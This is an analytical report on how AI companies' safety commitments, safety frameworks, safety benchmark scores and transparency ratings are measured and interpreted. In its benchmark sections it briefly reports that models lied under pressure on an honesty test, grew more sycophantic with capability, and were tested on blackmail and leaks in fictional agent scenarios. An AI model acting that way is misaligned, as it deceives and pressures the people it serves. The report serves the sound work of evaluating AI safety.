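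A zero means the researchers found no public document from the company that met their criteria. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything, and a company that protects its weights well has good reasons not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each weight-security point, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Some published statements were too vague to count. For example, Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

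A point, like a zero, may be weak evidence of what a company does. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they could hardly fail. Without this commitment, the overall average drops to about 47%. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

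The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, after it had signed, and scored no companies that hadn't signed. Every signatory reports its models' capabilities, for instance, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its business already fitted the commitments better, rather than because it signed earlier.

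A stronger study would apply the same indicators to documents from early 2023 and to similar companies that never signed. Suppose signatories had risen from 35% to 53% while the other companies rose from 20% to 33%. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the commitments would account for about 5 points of the signatories' 18-point gain. For future commitments, Wang and colleagues suggest the easier step of having each company publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it did about each promise.

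### The Seoul commitments and the adoption count

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to check because each company agreed to publish a specific document. This document, called a safety framework, sets out how the company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, also announced that the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Four more companies signed later.

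METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which signatories have published safety frameworks. By December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20.

| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published no framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
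| Signed later | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without specifically addressing severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. A more generous count could therefore reach 14. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 in October 2025 because it included Shanghai AI Lab, which had not signed in Seoul.

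The count was again 12 in March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* covers only nine companies, but it found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework more than two years after promising one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had made no such promise in Seoul, had no framework either.

Somewhat more than half of the companies that signed in Seoul later published a framework. That is better evidence of changing norms than the signatures alone, but the count gives a two-page outline the same weight as a detailed policy. SaferAI, another non-profit, scores the frameworks' quality. The count also gives a policy the same weight after the company has rewritten it.

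### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has since issued eight more versions, but all nine are counted as one framework in the adoption count.

The early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. In the 2025 version, the company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took that as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

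The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. The gap between the two is widest for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish reports on its progress.

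Anthropic still promises to delay such highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for and gives it as the reason for the change. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

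Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected the capability thresholds to be clear, but they weren't. Its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, which didn't prove that they were dangerous, and slower studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for a single company. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

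The new policy also adds requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it did not lower any existing safeguards.

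Their defence is reasonable, but it weakens the adoption count as evidence of changing norms. If the pledge was never likely to bind, the count overstated the norm before February 2026 as well as after. If the pledge did have some force, Anthropic has given it up. Williams and Freund themselves think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have brought more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report.

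Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has since moved a little in the other direction. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too. In the latest version, from July 2026, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its specific commitments apply, but it does not promise to pause in those cases.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed a model's public release by six weeks and limited its use by employees, because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the training of the next model. Earlier that month, the company had disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated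 research. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based that conclusion on what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

Anyone who had read only the policy would have thought Anthropic was less likely to pause in 2026 than in 2025. The delay shows that a company can act on a norm after removing it from its written commitments. But this is one mild case. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if a pause were long and clearly expensive.

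### Pledges that depend on competitors

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Citing the gap between companies' words and conduct, it also concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the institute's grades with caution, but anyone can check the wording of the frameworks.

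Williams, Dreksler and colleagues had done so in 2025. They found that six of the 13 frameworks allowed for comparisons with competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The clauses vary a good deal:

- **Anthropic** first allowed itself to loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this to any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.
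- **Google DeepMind** added a line in February 2025 under which its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept a provision for lower security when public models with similar capabilities are less secure.
- **OpenAI** added its clause in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It promises to do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer.
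- **Meta** counts a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat, which seems to let a model off if a competitor's could do the same damage.

Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available, which may include competitors' models.

Such clauses have some justification, because a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. But a company that relies on this reasoning has to know that the other model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that companies can know these things about a competitor. In May 2025 Anthropic could not even say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

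Even with perfect information, the argument fails for harms that grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second chatbot with the same fault will reach more people. Small concessions can also add up. A company that accepts ten successive 5% increases in risk, because each seems negligible, has raised the risk by 63%. And one careless developer could give all the others an excuse to relax their standards at once.

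Anthropic's 2026 policy reverses the default. Under the old clause, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts with more modest plans and promises to go further if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, the two policies could lead to similar safeguards. In practice it often won't know, and it will then stay with the modest plans, where the old policy would have kept the stronger safeguards.

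These clauses mean that the 12 frameworks are not independent commitments, because several would weaken together if one important developer defected. The number of frameworks is therefore least reliable as a measure of the norm in the conditions where the norm matters most.

### When a norm becomes law

Publishing a safety framework is now partly a legal duty, and that duty does not depend on what competitors do. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act.

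These rules make it easier for officials to check whether a company has a framework and published it on time. Officials also receive information that the public may not, such as the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the safety and security reports under the EU Code, which Williams and Freund mention. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so breaking a promise in it can be an offence. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, could only record that they had found no evidence that a promise was kept.

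It is still difficult to check whether the framework is any good. A developer can easily comply with vague thresholds it set itself, and a law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If a regulator found that Anthropic had complied with the law, that would not necessarily show that it had kept its more ambitious promises.

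The conversion also covers only part of the original norm. SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework, but not to promise to pause. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found the EU rules ambiguous on clauses about competitors. The Code seems to let a company relax its security if comparable models are already openly available, but it is less clear whether it may do the same with its safeguards against other risks.

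Once the law requires a framework, having one is weaker evidence of a company's own convictions, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law. If the remaining signatories published theirs under legal pressure, the count would rise from 12 to 20 without any of them changing its views. The original 12 would become less informative too, because nobody could tell which of them would have stopped publishing if the law had allowed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, five large developers published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The extra detail may reflect legal advice as much as concern about risk.

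Companies that the laws do not cover, and practices that go beyond what the laws require, would provide better evidence about the voluntary norm. Still, a legal duty may reduce risk more than a sincere norm, because Anthropic could drop its pause pledge by issuing a new version of its policy but cannot repeal SB 53.

### Who can take credit for safety frameworks

Several organisations can plausibly claim to have made safety frameworks normal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with introducing the concept in 2023. Anthropic, the first company to adopt a framework, says that its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow within a few months, and that the principles behind such policies helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. The British and South Korean governments can claim credit for getting 16 companies to sign safety commitments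 in Seoul, and legislators can claim credit for making the practice last.

All of these claims could be true at once, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Consider just two causes, Anthropic's example and the Seoul summit, and suppose there would have been no frameworks with neither, 4 with the example alone, 2 with the summit alone, and 12 with both. Without the example there would have been 10 fewer frameworks, and without the summit 8 fewer. If each side honestly reports how many frameworks depended on it, they claim 18 between them, though only 12 exist.

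The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging what each cause adds across every order in which the causes could have arrived. The example adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if second, so its share is 7. The summit adds 2 or 8, so its share is 5. The shares now sum to 12. However, the figures of 4 and 2 are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

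Publication dates are weak evidence of what prompted each framework. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic and well before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have been the cause. Google DeepMind published in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and only days before the summit, so either Anthropic's example or the summit could have prompted it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit that the Seoul signatories had set as their deadline. The commitments therefore probably affected at least the timing, though these three companies might still have published a year later without them.

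Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, while the non-signatories DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not. This is limited evidence that signing led companies to publish, because the companies most willing to publish a framework were probably also the most willing to sign. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which suggests that Anthropic influenced what companies wrote but doesn't show that they would have written nothing otherwise.

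In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how such influence might work (Amodei, 2026). He recalls asking new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice once a few recruits had done so. His account is specific enough to check, but it comes from the head of a company whose strategy depends on it being true. The best evidence would be in the other companies' files, where dated drafts and emails could show whether work on a framework began after a rival published one, after candidates complained, after a government asked, or before any of these.

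The same standard of evidence should apply to bad influence as to good. Anthropic widened its clause about competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April. Anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading safety frameworks based only on the order of publication should also blame it for spreading these clauses, which weaken the frameworks.

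## Scores on safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark tests a model using a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, whereas a safety framework describes what a company intends to do. Researchers often cite a higher score as evidence that their work made AI safer, and companies do the same when they release a model.

A model's score on a safety benchmark may rise only because the model became more capable. A model that knows more will give fewer false answers on a truthfulness test, even if nobody did any safety work on it. Safetywashing means presenting such general capability gains as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test to identify which benchmarks are open to this.

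### How the test works

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have mean zero and standard deviation one, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

Each model's capability score is its value on the table's first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table.

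Finally, they compared the capability scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order. It is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

Here is a toy version with five invented models, two capability benchmarks (knowledge and maths) and two safety benchmarks. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

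| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 45 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 70 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 65 | 70 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first principal component weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average on both, so its capability score is (1.41 + 1.41) / √2 ≈ 2.0.

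For five models without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that D and E swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The truthfulness test therefore adds little information about these models beyond what the capability tests provide. In the jailbreak ranking, model C comes first although it is only fourth on capability. S is 24 and the correlation is −0.2.

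### The 2024 results

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. (The paper writes correlations as percentages, so the 0.787 for MT-Bench appears there as 78.7%.)

| Subject | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
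| Supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check | QuALITY | 0.888 |
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 0.822 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 |
| Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | Calibration error | 0.201 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.314 |
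| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.875 |

The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. They were more sycophantic and correctly answered more questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The weapons result is almost guaranteed, because WMDP is a knowledge test on which correct answers lower the score.

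The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a benchmark measures safety or capability. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence. Both have a calibration error of zero. But on the Brier score, another common measure for which lower is better, the first model gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, and in the 2024 data it had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy.

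Most bias benchmarks had low correlations, but the part of the bias test BBQ in which the text gives enough information to answer had a correlation of 0.768. BBQ's creators had included that part only for comparison with the ambiguous questions, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

These figures are out of date. The strongest models in the study were from the same generation as Llama-3 70B (early 2024), and both models and training methods have changed a great deal since.

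### Reading the correlations

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Someone who scored models by tossing coins would also get a correlation near zero.

A safety gain can be real even if the benchmark score correlates highly with general capability. If a model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines because it knows more medicine, its users are better off. But safety research may not deserve the credit, since the next, larger model would probably have brought the same gain without it. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that more capable models will still have.

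The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's companion post, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself did nothing for safety. The commenter added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with extra safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not last, but defended them as a starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist. In the post, the team noted that truthfulness had tracked capability less closely in weaker models, and thought sycophancy might also come to track capability more closely as models improve.

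A more basic objection is that capability gains can themselves make AI safer, because a more capable system makes fewer careless mistakes. Ren and colleagues accept that such a system causes fewer accidents, but answer that it is also more useful to someone planning an attack, so the overall risk need not fall. They propose judging safety research by differential progress, meaning improvements in safety out of proportion to improvements in everything else. This is a sensible rule for deciding what safety researchers should work on, but it doesn't settle whether a more capable model is safer overall. That depends on how much harm the avoided accidents and the added misuse would each cause, which correlations between test scores can't show.

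### Repeats on newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the study. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on their own subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the problem Ren and colleagues described persists in models newer than the ones Ren's team tested.

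One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy figure is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

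One solution is to design tests that separate safety from capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave each model tasks that rewarded a false statement, such as drafting a press release. They also asked it neutrally about the same fact several times to establish what it believed. They counted a lie only if the model's statement under pressure contradicted that belief, so a model that is sincerely wrong loses points for accuracy but not for honesty. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. A truthfulness test that mixed the two could have shown models improving with more computing power even as they became less honest.

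The evidence is less clear for agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded that comparison to 40 models. Two of the safety benchmarks correlated −0.64 with each other across seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared across 18 models. Correlations from a handful of models, including those in the toy example, can easily arise by chance from the choice of models.

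Public rankings now often report capability and safety separately. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Center's capability rankings in late 2025 but came ninth on its risk index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and first on safety. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, reported in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that models trained to reason step by step were far more capable than others but about as safe. Higher capability scores did not reliably come with higher safety scores, at least on tests chosen to measure safety separately from capability.

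### Different scores for the same answers

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still give an arbitrary score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and scored every model's answers to each set of prompts with all five scoring methods. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of answers to that benchmark's own prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful detail, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

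The scorers agreed more about which models were safest and least safe than about how to rank those in the middle. One model adapted for finance had rankings that spanned nine of the 13 places. Agreement also depended on the subject. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 on fraud but only 0.29 on privacy.

Some scoring rules reward a model that makes no judgement. R-Judge, one of the agent benchmarks in the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. It scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

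Averages hide further differences. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined Stanford's HELM Safety, which the Future of Life Institute uses as one indicator in its company ratings. In three of its four datasets on refusing harmful requests, the average model passed more than 90% of items, so those datasets barely separate the models. The fourth, HarmBench, does separate them, but the pattern of passes and failures didn't fit a single underlying tendency to refuse. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 items ask for copyrighted text. A model that fails all of those and passes everything else scores 75%. A model that refuses all of them but helps with a third of the other harmful requests also scores 75%, though most people would consider it far more dangerous.

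### From a score to a risk

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that few estimate either. Of these benchmarks, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which show how often a model fails on the chosen prompts rather than how often it will fail in use. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Most (81%) test only for dangers their designers already knew about.

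Yu and colleagues propose connecting a score to real use by multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, these subjects made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. By this formula, out of every 100,000 requests of all kinds, the model would respond badly to roughly one request about self-harm and 900 about sexual content. (The paper's table gives 120 for the latter, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Bad responses about sexual content would therefore be about 800 times as common as those about self-harm, although the failure rate is only seven times as high.

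Harm also depends on severity as well as exposure, since one bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death. In a second example, about American teenagers, Yu and colleagues added weights for severity. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on rough usage figures, but it shows that two models with the same score can pose very different risks.

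This approach suits harms common enough to appear in conversation records. It is much less useful for catastrophes, because no record shows how often someone will seriously try to build a biological weapon with a model's help.

### Citing a benchmark gain as a contribution to safety

A researcher who cites a benchmark gain should first subtract the part that capability explains. In the toy example, the line that best fits the truthfulness scores is

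truthfulness = 52 + 10 × capability.

Suppose a new model has a capability score of 2.5 and gets 79 for truthfulness, 9 points more than the previous best. The line predicts 77, so only 2 points are left that safety work might explain. The original five models were 3 to 8 points off the line, so being 2 points above it is no evidence that the safety work achieved anything.

A better approach is to train two copies of the same model, one with the new safety method and one without, and give both the safety test and capability tests. If truthfulness rises by 9 points and capability stays the same, the method probably caused the gain. A method that teaches refusal also needs a test with harmless requests, because Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. A second scorer would show whether the gain depends on one definition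 of harm, and repeated runs would show whether it exceeds the noise. Such checks are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even a careful result supports only a narrow claim, such as that the method makes a model less likely to help with fraud on a particular test. The result lowers risk only if someone who builds or releases models acts on it. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who develop safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said that their safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and attacks by testers, not on published benchmarks. One saw published benchmarks partly as public relations. Five interviews can't establish what the industry does, but they suggest that a researcher should also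 look for a company that adopted the method or held back a release because of the score. Either action would be stronger evidence of a contribution to safety than the score itself.

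## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and how companies respond to being scored

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on how much they publish about their foundation models, which are large models, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses. A team led from Stanford University has published three editions. The average score out of 100 rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Companies that wrote reports for the later editions could see the questions, so the index shows how companies behave when they know what they will be scored on.

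### How the index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) divides transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 32 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power, 33 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 35 concern its distribution and use. The researchers picked a flagship model from each of ten companies and searched for what the company had published about it. Two of them scored every indicator independently, agreed on 85%, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object. All ten replied, and eight contested some of their scores.

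Companies earn points for disclosing information, not for behaving well. A company that states what it pays the people who produce its training data earns the point for wages, even if the pay is low. The researchers also marked generously and usually rounded half-points up.

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write the reports themselves. Of the 19 companies they approached, 14 did so, and each chose which of its models to treat as its flagship. The researchers scored the reports and sent them back. Over several weeks of emails and video calls, a company could then raise its score by publishing more information.

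### The rise in 2024

During this process, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. About two-thirds of the 21-point rise therefore came from information that was not public when the researchers began asking. The rest may have come from several sources, including documents the researchers had overlooked in 2023 and a change in which companies took part.

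This is among the clearest evidence that a scorecard has changed what AI companies do. The effects of most indirect safety work are hard to attribute, but here companies provided the information in reply to a request. AI21 Labs is the best example because both editions scored it on the same model, Jurassic-2, and its score rose from 25 to 75. In the process, it released the model's first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) and an estimate of the carbon emitted in training. It might have published these eventually, but it had not done so before the researchers asked.

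For comparison, an earlier audit found that face-recognition systems from three companies worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies that the auditors tested for the first time had gaps about as large as the original ones. This suggests that the first audit drove the improvement.

Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison for the index and found almost no difference. The six companies they rated for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, one point below the eight they had rated before. Asking companies for a report seems to have mattered more than having already published a poor score for them. The comparison is rough because all 14 companies had volunteered. Also, three of the six newcomers had released their models' weights, compared with three of the other eight, and companies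 that do so tend to score higher.

Much of the new information was easy for the companies to disclose. The largest share concerned labour, mainly because several companies stated that they used no outside workers to produce training data. OpenAI gained its one extra point by explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Twelve of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm and only four earned the one for evaluating deliberate misuse. Computing power was a partial exception. The average score for it rose from 17% to 51%, and six companies gave new information about how much computing their models had used.

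### The fall in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.7, down 17 points from 2024. Most of the drop comes from a change in which companies the team rated, though in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team said that the industry was withholding key information.

Nine companies appear in both editions, and six of them in all three.

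| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

(The 2025 paper also gives lower scores in places for Anthropic and Meta, 43 and 28, but only the figures in the table fit its published average.)

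The average for these nine companies fell from 55.3 to 49.2, or about 6 points. The other 11 points of the decline came from changes in which companies were scored. Five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024 were no longer in the index, and the four new ones, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

Even the 6-point change should be interpreted carefully, because Mistral alone accounts for two-thirds of it. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources. The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times averaged 56.0 in 2024 and 54.1 in 2025. Their average changed little because sharp increases for IBM and Writer mostly offset declines for the other five.

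The test had also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter, such as the one on capabilities, where any clear description of several capabilities used to earn a point and a company must now list those it specifically trained for. Others became easier. A company now has to name only its top five data sources of each kind, and it can earn some points by naming a supplier that holds the missing figure. The scores alone don't show whether the new list is harder overall, or by how much.

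Any repeated scorecard has problems whether or not its list of criteria changes. If the researchers never change the list, companies learn which vague answers earn points, and the index misses new practices such as training on AI-generated data. If they do change it, nobody can tell whether a lower score means that a company disclosed less or that the test got harder. One solution is to score a few companies on both lists in the year of the change. Suppose Meta's 2025 disclosures would have earned 45 points on the old list. Then 15 of the 29 points it lost would be due to less disclosure, and the other 14 would be due to the new list.

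### Information that companies stopped publishing

Some of the fall is real, because Wan and colleagues name particular facts that companies disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data; computing, energy and emissions from training | None of these |
| OpenAI | Its computing provider; how it enforces its usage rules | No provider; a much thinner account of enforcement |
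| Meta | Type and number of chips used in training; the kinds of behaviour it restricts | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number; nothing similar on behaviour |
| Mistral | Model weights | No weights for its new flagship |

In each case, the company published less about a newer model than it had about an older one. The evidence is strongest for Meta, which lost points in all three parts of the index. Meta wrote its own report for the index, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed much. It had published a technical report for Llama 2 but released none for Llama 4. OpenAI also wrote its own report, so at least part of its 14-point loss probably reflects a real decline.

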